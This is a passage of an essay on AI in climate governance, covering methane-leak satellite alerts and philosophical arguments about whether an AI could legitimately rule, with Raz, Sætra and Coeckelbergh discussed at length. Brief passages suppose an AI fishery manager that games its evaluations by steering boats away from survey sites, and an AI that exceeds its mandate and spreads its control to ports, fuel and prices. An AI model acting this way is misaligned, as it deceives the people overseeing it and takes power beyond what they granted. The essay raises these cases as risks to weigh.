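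Some useful tools already exist, though most are modest. US officials have used C-ROADS, a simulator from the non-profit Climate Interactive and MIT, to add up countries' pledges and estimate the resulting warming. It uses ordinary equations, not machine learning. ChatClimate uses a language model to answer questions from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Carbon Brief's *Interactive* (2026) lets anyone track changes to the negotiating texts. None of these tools proposes terms or represents a country.

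The AI announcement that drew attention at COP31 was an Antalya pledge on making AI more sustainable, not on delegating climate problems to it. The pledge asked countries to support AI and to power it sustainably, according to The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026). By 16 November it had attracted 80 endorsements and 271 commitments, while negotiators remained deadlocked on finance, fossil fuels and adaptation, allAfrica (2026) reported.

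In *We Need A COP-bot*, the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder imagines a much larger system. He wrote the essay during the 2025 summit in Brazil and calls it a general sketch. There is no working COP-bot to test. His AI "does not negotiate or decide but observes, facilitates, and clarifies". At the summit, it would compare every new draft with earlier ones, find precedents in past decisions, and record each adopted commitment with an indicator and a deadline. Small delegations would have the same information as large ones.

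A second layer would help households and towns translate national targets into local choices, such as fitting a heat pump, and would record the obstacles they met. If many people abandoned the same rebate form halfway through, officials would find out. Schroeder takes the idea of linked feedback loops from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who helped design a computerised system for running Chile's economy in the early 1970s.

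Current language models could probably do much of the work in the drafting room, although delegations would need to check their answers, since one misread clause could matter for years. Better tracking of changes to the text would save time and make it harder for a large delegation to slip a change past a small one. It would not have stopped countries from rejecting the Antalya agreement, because they knew what it left out.

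Schroeder would leave enforcement to other institutions rather than the COP-bot. Development banks would release loans when its data showed that a country had met a milestone, importers would base carbon tariffs on its figures, and regulators would use them to judge financial risk. These institutions have leverage, but if a bank withholds a loan whenever the system reports a missed milestone, the system is in effect deciding who gets the loan. An error would then cost a country money, as income averaging cost people money under Robodebt. The pressure would also be greater on a poor country that needs a World Bank loan than on a rich country that can miss its target and borrow elsewhere.

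### Satellites that find methane leaks

Schroeder's plan assumes that governments and lenders would act on better information. Methane is a good test of this assumption because satellites can now detect large leaks, and many are cheap to fix. Ton for ton, methane traps about 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years, but it stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade, so cutting emissions slows warming quickly. Operators that repair leaks can also sell the gas they save.

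The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which uses satellite images to detect methane leaks. Methane absorbs particular infrared wavelengths of the sunlight reflected from the ground, so a leak appears as a plume where those wavelengths are dimmer. AI models screen images from more than 30 satellite instruments for likely plumes. Clouds, bright soil and sensor noise can produce similar patterns, so an analyst checks each likely plume before UNEP notifies the government and the operator.

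UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that AI lets analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data. The models had already flagged 80 to 85 percent of the leaks that analysts later confirmed. The human check matters because that figure doesn't measure how often the models raised false alarms.

By June 2026, MARS had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries, but only 13 percent had received a response, according to UNEP (2026). The response rate had risen from about 1 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2025, but had barely changed since. UNEP counts a response when someone investigates the alert and sends information back, so the share of alerts that led to a repair is even smaller.

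*Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (Sustainability Online, 2026) gives the latest count of confirmed results: 46 major sources addressed in 13 countries by November. Comparing these 46 sources with the 5,000 alerts would exaggerate the failure, because one source can trigger many alerts and an operator may fix a leak without telling UNEP. A single repair can also have a large effect. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak, with a near-term effect equal to taking half a million cars off the road each year.

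Response rates differ widely between countries, although all receive the same kind of alert. By June 2026, ten had reached the 80 percent rate that UNEP wants worldwide by 2030. Yemen, Argentina and Oman were at or near 100 percent in late 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings*. Some governments that don't respond may lack staff who can interpret an alert or reach the site, and UNEP plans to train them, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The non-profit Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices to companies in 13 US states in 2026, and only about half responded. Its chief executive told Colman and colleagues that states differ in their incentives and penalties, and many lack personnel.

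For large leaks, then, lack of information is no longer the main obstacle. This is discouraging for carbon dioxide, because cutting it often means replacing a power station or a steelworks rather than tightening a valve. If alerts about cheap repairs usually go unanswered, a dashboard showing that a country is behind on an expensive target seems unlikely to do better by itself.

Information about countries' total methane emissions is still scarce. The large leaks that satellites track in detail account for a minority of the world's methane, a UNEP scientist told Eos, and nobody has broad coverage of the millions of smaller sources. The Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) adds that satellite data suggest miscounting in some countries' official figures. Members of a treaty limiting national methane emissions would need better totals to tell who was complying. Satellites and AI could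 help with that, provided the members had already agreed how to respond to a breach.

### Machen and Pearce's democratic concerns

MARS monitors one gas, and its criterion for success is clear. Other uses of AI in climate policy involve choices about whom to protect and what to give up. In *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, Machen and Pearce (2025) worry that AI could settle such choices before the public has discussed them.

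Machen and Pearce are first concerned that AI narrows the options. An optimiser needs a numerical goal, so things that are easy to count tend to displace things that aren't. A farming system that maximises yield and stored carbon may ignore inherited knowledge of the land that protects the wider ecosystem. The system's weights are political decisions, but the public may never see them. Climate models already influence which places governments protect from flooding and which they abandon, and Machen and Pearce fear that AI trained on the same data will repeat the injustices in those choices.

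Machen and Pearce also expect that policymakers would rely more on software engineers and less on ecologists, and that power would move towards companies in the United States and China. Letting citizens question climate reports through a chatbot would not give them a say in policy. Members of the public could argue about values in the UK's climate assemblies, but Machen and Pearce point out that even those assemblies lose legitimacy if experts offer them too few options.

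Their third concern is accountability. When a system involves many developers, data suppliers and officials, each can blame another. Monitoring may expose illegal logging, but it can also help the authorities watch the indigenous people who live in the forest. Machen and Pearce argue that making something visible improves accountability only where governance is strong, and the methane alerts support this. They add that forecasts of water conflict "hotspots" draw attention to the places that suffer rather than to whoever caused the shortage, which could weaken the principle that polluters pay.

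Talk of a climate emergency makes these problems worse, in their view. A leader who takes emergency powers is at least easy to identify, and the powers are supposed to end. AI could bring in faster and less accountable decisions as a matter of routine, with no end date and no obvious person to blame. (Whether an emergency could justify authoritarian rule is a separate argument, which the next section takes up.)

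Machen and Pearce accept the use of AI, but they want tools built for particular tasks, with their output treated as one source of knowledge among many. They also want experts and the public to debate the values inside the systems, and policymakers to give weight to knowledge that is hard to measure. Most of their evidence comes from other fields and from earlier climate models, so they warn of harm without measuring it. Their warning applies much more to a system that allocates flood defences than to MARS. But MARS can also miss leaks, because satellites work best under clear skies, so a sunny country may receive more alerts than a cloudy one with the same leaks.

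### Who could authorise an AI across borders

A national parliament can question or abolish its advisory climate council. An AI that set binding emissions limits for many countries would not answer to any single parliament, and each way of authorising it has a serious difficulty.

The most familiar way for states to delegate climate decisions to an AI is a treaty that each state ratifies. This respects states' consent, but it binds only those that join, so the others can still free ride. Ratification is also a weaker form of consent than it appears, because some governments that could sign were never freely elected, and an elected one may sign terms that most of its citizens oppose.

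Countries could instead agree to be bound by a majority vote, but they would have to choose how to count the votes. One vote per state would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would give China and India together over a third of the total, and weighting them by financial contribution would favour the countries that have done much of the polluting. The democratic argument for obeying a majority depends on people sharing institutions that treat them as equals. The EU has a parliament and a court that partly play this role for its members, but the world has no equivalent.

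Good results might supply some authority on Raz's service account, if governments met goals they already shared more reliably by following the AI. That could cover a method for measuring methane. It could not cover the division of cuts, because governments disagree about what a fair division is. Suppose two countries must halve their combined emissions, from 1,400 million tonnes to 700 million:

| | Rich country | Poor country |
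|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 400 million |
| Emissions now (million tonnes) | 1,000 | 400 |
| Limit if both cut by half | 500 | 200 |
| Limit if everyone gets an equal share | 140 | 560 |

The first rule still allows each person in the rich country to emit ten times as much as each person in the poor one. The second allows the poor country's emissions to grow by 40 percent and requires the rich country's to fall by 86 percent. A rule based on past emissions would probably require even larger cuts from the rich country, while an instruction to cut wherever it is cheapest could place most of the cuts in the poor one. An AI can calculate the limits under each rule, but whoever writes its goal chooses which rule it applies.

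Poorer countries could therefore contest the goal before they contest any particular decision. They could also challenge the data, since other countries own most of the satellites. They could object to tariffs or loan conditions that cost them more than they cost their richer neighbours, and they are likely to complain about who controls the technology. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, warn of "algorithmic colonialism", in which systems trained on Western data carry Western values into poorer countries while a few companies in richer countries keep the profits.

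A right to object is of little use to a government that cannot inspect the system. UNEP makes key MARS datasets and code openly available, which lets outside experts check its work. If a system proposed national limits, every country should also be able to rerun it with a different goal and have its own experts examine the result, with funding for both. Any government could then bring its alternative figures to the talks, where countries would still have to agree on which to use.

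## Whether better results can justify rule by AI

While governments argue over an AI's alternative figures, people elsewhere may lose their homes and harvests. One response is to let the AI decide, on the ground that it would decide better. The argument deserves a careful answer, because the people who suffer most from collective failure often had no part in it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, points to Pacific islanders and future generations. Set out in steps, the case is:

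1. Some collective failures cause grave harm, much of it to people who had no say in the decisions behind it.
2. An AI system with the power to make and enforce decisions would prevent much of that harm.
3. People facing grave harm have a claim to the better outcome, and this claim outweighs other people's interest in keeping control.
4. The AI system should therefore have that power.

The first premise is hard to dispute. For example, people in poor countries who waited for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 had no vote in the countries that had bought many of the doses.

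The second premise depends on what AI rule is compared with. Suppose overfishing costs a fishery £10 million a year, an AI ruler would save £8 million of that, and the fishers would save £7 million by adopting a rule drafted by an AI. Only the extra £1 million counts in favour of giving the AI power, because the fishers can save the rest while still making the decision themselves. The formula that nearly matched an AI planner in the flower experiments suggests that the difference can be small, but it would be large if the fishers never adopted any rule. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) also cites Hélène Landemore's argument that diverse groups can outperform individual experts by deliberating together, but points out that it does not cover a system whose abilities are unlike those of any human group.

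The third premise bases a right to rule on a claim to help. If a ship's captain collapses and a passenger steers away from the rocks, the passenger has acted well but does not become captain for the rest of the voyage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between justification for giving and enforcing orders, the power to create a duty to obey, and a full right to rule. Preventing a disaster might justify some enforcement without establishing that power or that right. Hobbes and Hume thought that people generally have a duty to obey any state that secures enough peace and public benefit, but most theorists now require more.

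### Sætra's magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) argues that a society should judge policies by its fundamental values and carry out the ones that best serve those values. If AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in some areas, he argues, it should have the power to do so. The defence is "shallow" partly because it leaves out bias, privacy and liberty. Two years later, Sætra and his colleagues criticised "Democratic AI".

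Sætra sets technical doubts aside by imagining a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it has far outperformed human experts and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reaches its answers.

Sætra considers five objections to using AI to govern. One, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people need to take part in politics to live well. He replies that few citizens make policy now, and that more might join in if politics dealt only with basic values. Another is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. He rejects this because it would also rule out brake assistance in cars.

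A third objection is that people could not understand the AI's decisions. Sætra answers that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and can judge those experts by their results. The philosopher John Danaher rejects this kind of reply, because already having a problem is no reason to accept a worse version of it. Sætra would hold the system's producers or a human oversight council accountable. But a council could do little if it had to rely on the system to judge its own policies.

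The remaining objection is that people will not consider a government legitimate if they do not participate in it. As worded, this concerns only perceived legitimacy, so it would no longer apply if everyone happily accepted the box. Critics of automation can also be vague about legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that much of the critical literature invokes legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it.

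Sætra also requires that citizens choose society's goals democratically, and that people supervise the system for bias and be able to scale it back or step in when it fails. The pandemic, for example, disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour. He did not believe that the AI of 2020 could support such a technocracy. Giving AI power also gives some power to its makers, who often have a profit motive. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra thinks people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it.

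### An AI fishery manager on Raz's account

Joseph Raz's service account is more exact about the role of good results. It has two conditions, which Placani (2021) sets out in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The normal justification thesis requires that people are likely to act better on their own reasons if they treat the authority's directives as binding. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Raz adds that meeting both conditions is not always enough, because other moral considerations may count.

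Placani uses the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants a well-run marina and does not care about water toys loses nothing of value by following the board's rule instead of deciding for herself. If making that decision were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might fail the independence condition.

An AI that sets fishing quotas can pass the first test. Suppose that 20 crews want to keep fishing for decades and that any catch above 1,000 tonnes a year shrinks the stock. Left to themselves, they land 70 tonnes each, or 1,400 in total. If the AI limits each crew to 50 tonnes and they all comply, they serve that aim better than they did on their own.

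But if only one crew obeys, the total falls only to 1,380 tonnes. The stock still shrinks, and that crew has given up 20 tonnes for almost no benefit. So whether the AI helps a crew act on its reasons depends on the other crews obeying too. An AI that forecast excellently but could not secure compliance would fail Raz's test when free riding is the problem.

A directive that meets the conditions also replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to weigh, which Raz calls pre-emption. A skipper could not justify landing 60 tonnes by pointing to high prices if the AI had already taken prices into account. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a manager's instructions may override an employee's views about efficiency and not the fact that a task is dangerous. Likewise, an order to haul in nets by Friday would not oblige a crew to sail into a gale.

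The independence condition is easy to meet for an estimate of the fish stock, since few people are worse off for not calculating it themselves. It is much harder to meet for a plan that closes the smallest harbour because larger boats can land the same fish more cheaply. The villagers may have good reason to decide for themselves whether their village keeps fishing, even if they decide badly. Raz concedes that the value of acting on the right reasons and the value of deciding for oneself sometimes cannot be compared. In those cases, it is undetermined whether the authority binds anyone.

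### Whether the fishers could know

Raz also requires that people be able to find out through reasonable inquiry whether an authority meets the two conditions. Otherwise they would obey the right authority only by luck. Placani doubts that people can satisfy this requirement.

One of her reasons is that the normal justification thesis only supports acting as if an authority were legitimate, not believing that it is. This seems the weakest part of her case. For Raz, an authority is legitimate largely because it meets the conditions, so evidence that it meets them is also evidence of its legitimacy. Her other reasons are harder to answer. People cannot know whether the independence condition holds if they cannot compare better decisions with the value of deciding for themselves, and they have no common standard for testing the manager if they disagree about what the right reasons are.

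Even with an agreed standard, gathering enough evidence could take decades. Suppose the annual value of the catch varies with weather and prices, with a standard deviation of 30 percent of its average, and the AI raises that average by 10 percent. Even if the fishers knew exactly what the average would have been without the AI, they would need about 70 years of results to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. If the AI raised the average by 50 percent, they would need only about three years.

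Rare disasters are also difficult to rule out. A manager with a 2 percent chance each year of destroying the fish stock has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without doing so. Fishers could learn faster by comparing many fisheries, but fisheries that all used the same AI might all fail at once.

Rost warns that a far more capable system could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. A manager that knew where surveyors counted fish could keep boats away from those sites while the rest of the stock declined. Surveys at random sites would help, as long as the fishers ran them independently of the manager.

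### The Green Leviathan

A fishery may have years to gather evidence, but the emergency argument is about cases where waiting could be disastrous. Hobbes thought that life without a strong central government would be brutal, so people needed an absolute authority, which he called Leviathan. In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, Coeckelbergh (2021) asks whether the climate crisis could justify a modern equivalent that used AI to save the planet.

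*Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (Ritter, 2022), a review of Coeckelbergh's book, describes the book's opening story. An eco-terrorist leaves prison after 20 years and finds humanity and nature safe, but smart technology now controls and manipulates everyone's behaviour, so the whole green world has become a prison. Coeckelbergh compares the case for such a regime to the Grand Inquisitor's argument in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* that free will is a burden and the Church should relieve people of it.

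A milder regime would nudge people, for example by making meat-free meals easier to choose. Coeckelbergh says that nudging preserves negative freedom (the absence of interference) but damages positive freedom (being in charge of one's own choices) because it bypasses people's reasoning. He still thinks tackling climate change probably requires some mixture of coercion and nudging.

Coeckelbergh rejects the choice between leaving everyone alone and letting an AI rule them. Following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, he understands freedom as what people are actually able to do with their lives. Restricting the use of polluting cars limits negative freedom but may leave more people able to live long and healthy lives. He also wants to protect people's ability to take part in politics, so citizens have to decide on such limits democratically. AI could help them see who damages the climate and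 who suffers from the damage.

Ritter admires the book but asks whether democratic institutions with global reach are politically possible. Coeckelbergh's argument shows that governments can restrict people without becoming authoritarian, so the need for strict climate policy is not in itself a reason to have an AI ruler. But the argument leaves open whether democracies will act in time.

The emergency argument has a similar feasibility problem. An AI has no power over states unless they give it control of their budgets, borders or police. Governments willing to do that could already sign a treaty with binding penalties, which would require them to give up less control. If one powerful state or company imposed the AI instead, everyone else would in practice be ruled by that state or company.

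Emergency powers are also easier to defend when they end soon. Rost gives the example of the Roman dictatorship, which was limited to six months and was meant to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within 16 days and resigned. Climate change will last for generations, so a Green Leviathan would have no obvious date to give up its power.

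### Expertise, equality and domination

As Rost explains, the political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best has the right to rule. A doctor may know which treatment would help a patient and still have no right to impose it. Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about whose judgement is best.

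Sætra discusses Estlund's related objection that giving educated people more votes would favour some social groups and bring in their biases. An AI's training data and its developers' choices can have the same effect, even though the AI does not belong to a social class. Estlund's challenge is weaker where nobody could reasonably dispute the test of expertise. For example, fishing crews that have agreed on a target for the fish stock can hardly object to measuring the stock with the more accurate of two methods, but they can reasonably object to treating an AI system as an expert on which crew deserves the larger quota.

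Thomas Christiano's defence of an equal say also requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. An AI might give every fisher's interests the same weight. But if nobody could verify this, a crew with a small quota would have to trust that it was being treated equally, whereas anyone can check that each crew has one vote.

This defence is harder to apply to people harmed by other countries' emissions. An islander whose home floods had no vote in those countries, so democracy within each state does not give her an equal say. But an AI ruler would not give her one either, and she could only hope that it counted her interests properly. Her exclusion is a stronger reason to give her a say, perhaps through representatives on the body that sets climate goals, than to take away everyone else's.

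The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. On his account, people are unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A slave whose kind master never interferes is therefore still unfree. Rost applies this to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions.

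The present situation also involves domination, since large emitters can harm small states without their permission. An AI that restrained large emitters could reduce domination if states controlled it together on equal terms, but if they could not control it, the AI would become a new source of domination in place of the emitters.

### Algocracy and public reasons

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean rule in which algorithms make or structure public decisions. He argues that decision-making is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it, and that relying on algorithms can reduce both participation and understanding. He thinks algorithmic reasoning that people cannot follow is at least as serious a problem as code that companies keep secret. He doubts that people can resist or adapt to algocracy without giving up other things they value about making decisions together.

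Rost distinguishes reasoning that better technical tools might reveal from reasoning that no human could follow even if it were fully visible. The second kind would weaken several safeguards. People who do not understand an official's decision can demand an explanation or dismiss the official. But if overseers cannot follow an AI's reasoning, they may be unable to assess its explanation or tell whether the AI should be dismissed.

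In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) thinks people can use algorithmic power properly if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to those with the authority to use it. In related work he adds a publicity requirement: reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that the standards of procedure and authority are met. An AI fishery manager might satisfy this requirement without explaining every calculation, but the crews would need to know who authorised it, what its goal was and whether it had followed the agreed rules.

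*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* answers the objection that democratic legislation already supplies public reasons for what algorithms do. It argues that lawmakers cannot foresee how each system will develop, and that asking for reasons again about a particular system forces those who run it to state its goals. Robodebt illustrates the need for this, because it used a test for debt that parliament had never approved.

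Human institutions also contain people who can object. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials with different views and incentives resisting each other. This resistance doesn't guarantee good government. The Australian government ignored its own lawyers' warning about Robodebt, but a fully automated department would have had no lawyers to warn it.

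Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the government's obligations and the public's rights. An official who hides the reasons for a decision may breach a duty to explain it, but an algorithm does not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that existing standards for human rulers apply to algorithms with less force, and that critics need new grounds for calling algocracy illegitimate.

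This does not make algocracy legitimate. Those grounds may lie partly in the conduct of the people behind the system. A minister who must give reasons for refusing someone's benefits should not be able to escape that duty by installing a program that gives none. The company that trains the system and the officials who carry out its decisions have duties too. Volkov's argument has most force against a ruler that nobody built or installed, such as Sætra's magical decision box. Even then, Christiano's complaint would remain, because people can lack an equal say whether or not their ruler has duties.

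### Whether past failure forfeits the right to decide

Perhaps people can lose their right to decide by using it badly. Courts remove trustees who squander the money they manage, and decades of rising emissions might look like a similar breach of trust.

But a court removes the trustee who did the damage, whereas a transfer of power to AI would also take power from people who did none. A citizen who had supported every climate measure would lose her say, and so would a teenager who had never voted. So would a farmer whose crops had failed in the heat, even though suffering like this was supposed to justify the transfer.

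Failure also does not always show poor judgement. Free riders in the four-player game have worked out the payoffs correctly, but the group lacks a rule that makes everyone contribute. Countries had released ozone-depleting chemicals for decades before they agreed on the Montreal Protocol. If they had lost the right to decide because of that earlier failure, they could not have made the treaty that helped to correct it.

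Even when a trustee deserves to be removed, a successor needs a separate claim to the role. The same would be true of an AI or the company that owned it. Another reason for caution is that colonial powers often justified their rule by saying that the people under it were unfit to govern themselves. In 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected this reasoning, declaring that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

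A narrower argument is that failure at a particular task is grounds for moving that task to a higher authority. Rost accepts demonstrated inability as one condition for such a transfer, but warns that nearly every area of policy would meet it if the higher authority were an AI more capable than any human institution. Legislatures might add powers one at a time because earlier transfers had gone well, and the AI might exceed its mandate in a crisis. The boundaries of a task are also often vague, so an AI in charge of fish stocks could find good reasons to control ports, fuel and food prices.

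Past failure can still weaken a state's claim to be left alone. A government whose emissions flood its neighbours cannot reasonably say that its energy policy concerns only its own citizens. The neighbours may have a claim to compensation or a say in how much it emits. Those remedies limit the government's freedom to harm others while leaving its citizens a voice in the rules they live under.

### Shared goals and disputed goals

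Sætra's division of labour, in which people choose the goals and AI chooses the means, suits cases where people have failed to reach a goal they share, but it gives an AI no right to settle a dispute about the goal. One way to tell a shared goal from a disputed one is to ask each party whether it would accept a plan if everyone else were certain to comply. In the four-player game, every player would accept, because all gain from full cooperation.

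A party that would refuse a plan even if everyone else were guaranteed to do their part disagrees with the plan itself. Coeckelbergh notes that people who face poverty, malaria or a lack of clean water may not see climate change as a priority. A guarantee that other countries would cut their emissions would not address their objection.

Agreement on a broad goal can also hide a dispute. Sætra himself accepts that technical questions are political too. Imagine that 20 crews tell an AI to "save the fishery", and that two plans would do so:

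| Plan | Annual catch, years 1–2 (tonnes) | Annual catch, years 3–10 (tonnes) | Ten-year total (tonnes) | Crews still in business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fishery for two years | 0 | 1,200 | 9,600 | 12 |
| Take a smaller catch every year | 800 | 800 | 8,000 | 20 |

An AI that maximised the catch would choose the closure, and one that protected livelihoods would choose the smaller catch. The crews thought they had settled the goal, but they had not said whether 1,600 tonnes of fish were worth eight bankruptcies. To keep to the division of labour, the AI would have to show the crews both plans and let them choose.

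Parties may also misrepresent their reasons. A crew that wants to keep fishing while everyone else stops has an incentive to claim a principled objection. A vote on a closure that binds every crew makes this pretence less useful, because a free rider who shares the goal gains more from a rule that covers everyone than from no rule. Crews that still vote against it probably have a real objection. If they lose, the others can justify asking them to comply on the grounds that everyone had an equal vote, which is a better reason than a forecast that the closure will produce more fish.

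## Legal and political rules for delegating power to experts

Democracies already give power to experts who know more than the voters and politicians overseeing them. Unelected central bankers set interest rates, and unelected regulators license medicines. The rules that constrain these experts are the nearest precedent for handing a collective action problem to an AI system. But governments wrote those rules for institutions staffed by people, and some may not work for software.

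### Central banks and broken promises

The main economic argument for an independent central bank is more about keeping promises than about expertise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in 1983. A government can temporarily raise employment by letting inflation run higher than people expected, because workers have already agreed to their wages. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they ask for higher pay, and the extra jobs disappear but the inflation remains.

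Suppose the government's payoff is

4 × (inflation − expected inflation) − inflation²/2,

with inflation in percent. The table gives the payoff for two levels of inflation.

| | People expect 0 percent | People expect 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0 percent | 0 | −16 |
| Government delivers 4 percent | 8 | −8 |

Whatever people expect, the government does best by delivering 4 percent inflation, so nobody believes a promise of zero. People expect 4 percent and get it, and the payoff is −8 when it could have been 0. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best promise to make today is one the government will want to break tomorrow. A central bank that cares only about stable prices, and that ministers cannot overrule, can make the promise believable.

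Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation since the 1950s, without visibly weaker growth or employment. Adam Posen argued, however, that strong domestic opposition to inflation could explain both the independence and the low inflation.

A fisheries minister may likewise promise to protect the stock and then raise the quota when crews protest. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2015 EU ministers set about seven in ten catch limits above the scientific advice, with an average excess of 20 percent. An AI that set the limits would not need the crews' votes. But the promise would be believable only if the law stopped ministers from overruling the AI, and such a law would work just as well for a panel of marine biologists.

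### Tucker's conditions for independence

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may put a decision beyond the reach of day-to-day politics. In outline, his conditions are:

- The legislature can state a clear goal, and the public's preferences about it are reasonably settled.
- Elected politicians would struggle to keep to that goal themselves.
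- The body's tools can be expected to work, and there are outside experts able to judge its performance.
- The body does not make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.
- The legislature is able to oversee the body, and to judge whether the whole arrangement still makes sense.
- Public esteem gives the people who run the body a reason to do the job well.

Tucker also wants the law to set the body's powers and procedures, and to settle in advance what happens in an emergency. The body should publish the principles that guide its discretion.

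Superior knowledge is not enough to satisfy these conditions, because a government can get knowledge by asking for advice. Setting a limit on the total catch could qualify if the crews agreed on a target for the stock and ministers kept giving in to pressure, but dividing that catch between harbours would not, because it decides who loses. The condition about esteem is hard to apply to an AI. Tucker expects central bankers to care about their reputations, and an AI system has no career to protect. The company that supplies the system has a reputation, but mainly with its customers, who may not be the people subject to the system's decisions.

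Central banks do not meet these conditions perfectly either. When they bought bonds on a huge scale after the 2008 financial crisis, they pushed up the price of assets, which helped people who already owned some. In Britain, ministers keep part of the decision by choosing the inflation target, which has been 2 percent since 2003, and the Bank of England sets the interest rate it thinks will meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor.

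### A committee that only advises

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to set a cap on the country's emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period, usually about 12 years in advance. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a level for each budget. Ministers then propose a budget, and Parliament votes on it. If ministers choose a different level from the committee's, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must reply.

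This makes breaking a promise embarrassing but still possible. It worked fairly well for setting targets, since governments adopted the recommended level for each of the first six budgets. Meeting the targets has been harder, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans to meet them were unlawful. Campaigners could bring those cases because the Act places duties on ministers; the committee itself cannot force anyone to act. A new parliamentary majority could also repeal the Act, as the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do in October 2025.

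A carbon budget affects drivers, farmers and steelworkers very differently, so it fails Tucker's condition about who gains and who loses. That is a good reason to leave the vote with Parliament, though people who want firm climate policy may see this as a weakness.

An AI could do much of the committee's modelling, and ministers could have the same duty to explain why they reject its recommendations. But if ministers have to give reasons only for rejecting the advice, they will find it easier to accept, and over time the AI could in practice set the budgets. Requiring reasons for accepting the advice as well would make this less likely.

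### Flint's emergency managers

Michigan let its governor appoint an emergency manager to run a city in financial trouble, with the powers of the mayor and council. In November 2012, voters repealed the law that allowed this. The next month, the legislature passed a similar law with spending attached, which protected it from another referendum. By 2013, managers were running cities where roughly half of the state's Black residents lived, but only about 2 percent of its white residents.

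Flint, a majority-Black city of about 100,000 people, had managers from late 2011 until April 2015. It had long bought treated lake water from Detroit. In April 2014, to save money until a new pipeline was ready, it began taking water from the Flint River. The state's environmental regulator wrongly told the city that it did not yet need to add chemicals to control corrosion. The water corroded old pipes and carried lead into people's homes.

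Residents complained about the colour and smell within weeks. General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant that October because it was corroding parts. In March 2015 the city council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water, but the emergency manager, Jerry Ambrose, refused, citing the cost, and called the vote "incomprehensible". He left office the next month, after agreeing to a state loan that barred the city from returning to Detroit's water without the state's permission.

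The city switched back in October 2015. By then researchers from Virginia Tech had found high levels of lead in the tap water, and the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha had shown that the share of young children with elevated lead in their blood had risen from 2.4 to 4.9 percent. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the area in 2014 and 2015 killed at least 12 people.

Working out who was responsible took years. Darnell Earley, the manager at the time of the switch, said he had carried out a decision local leaders had already made. The council had voted in 2013 to join the new pipeline, but it had not voted to use river water in the meantime. A task force appointed by the governor, Rick Snyder, concluded in 2016 that the managers had made the decision to use the river, that the state was accountable for it, and that the environmental regulator bore the main responsibility for the contamination.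 Prosecutors charged nine people in 2021, including Snyder. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the prosecutors had used an invalid procedure, and the last cases failed the following year. Residents received a civil settlement of $626 million, most of it from the state.

Flint's elected council might have made the same switch, since it would have had the same bad advice from the regulator. But the council tried to reverse the decision almost seven months before the state did. It had mismanaged money, but it was still a useful source of information about water because its members had to face the people drinking it. The managers answered to the governor, and their job was to repair the city's finances, a goal that did not measure the harm the switch caused. An AI planner with a narrow goal could fail in the same way.

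### Lessons from administrative law

American administrative law deals with this kind of problem because Congress and the courts oversee agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks what people who want AI systems to help govern AI can learn from this law. His examples concern AI companies and regulators, but the rules also extend to shared resources. The table applies them to an AI that sets fishing quotas.

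| Question | Rule for US agencies | Possible rule for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| When may it decide? | Congress has given it an "intelligible principle" to follow | Parliament has set a target for the fish stock |
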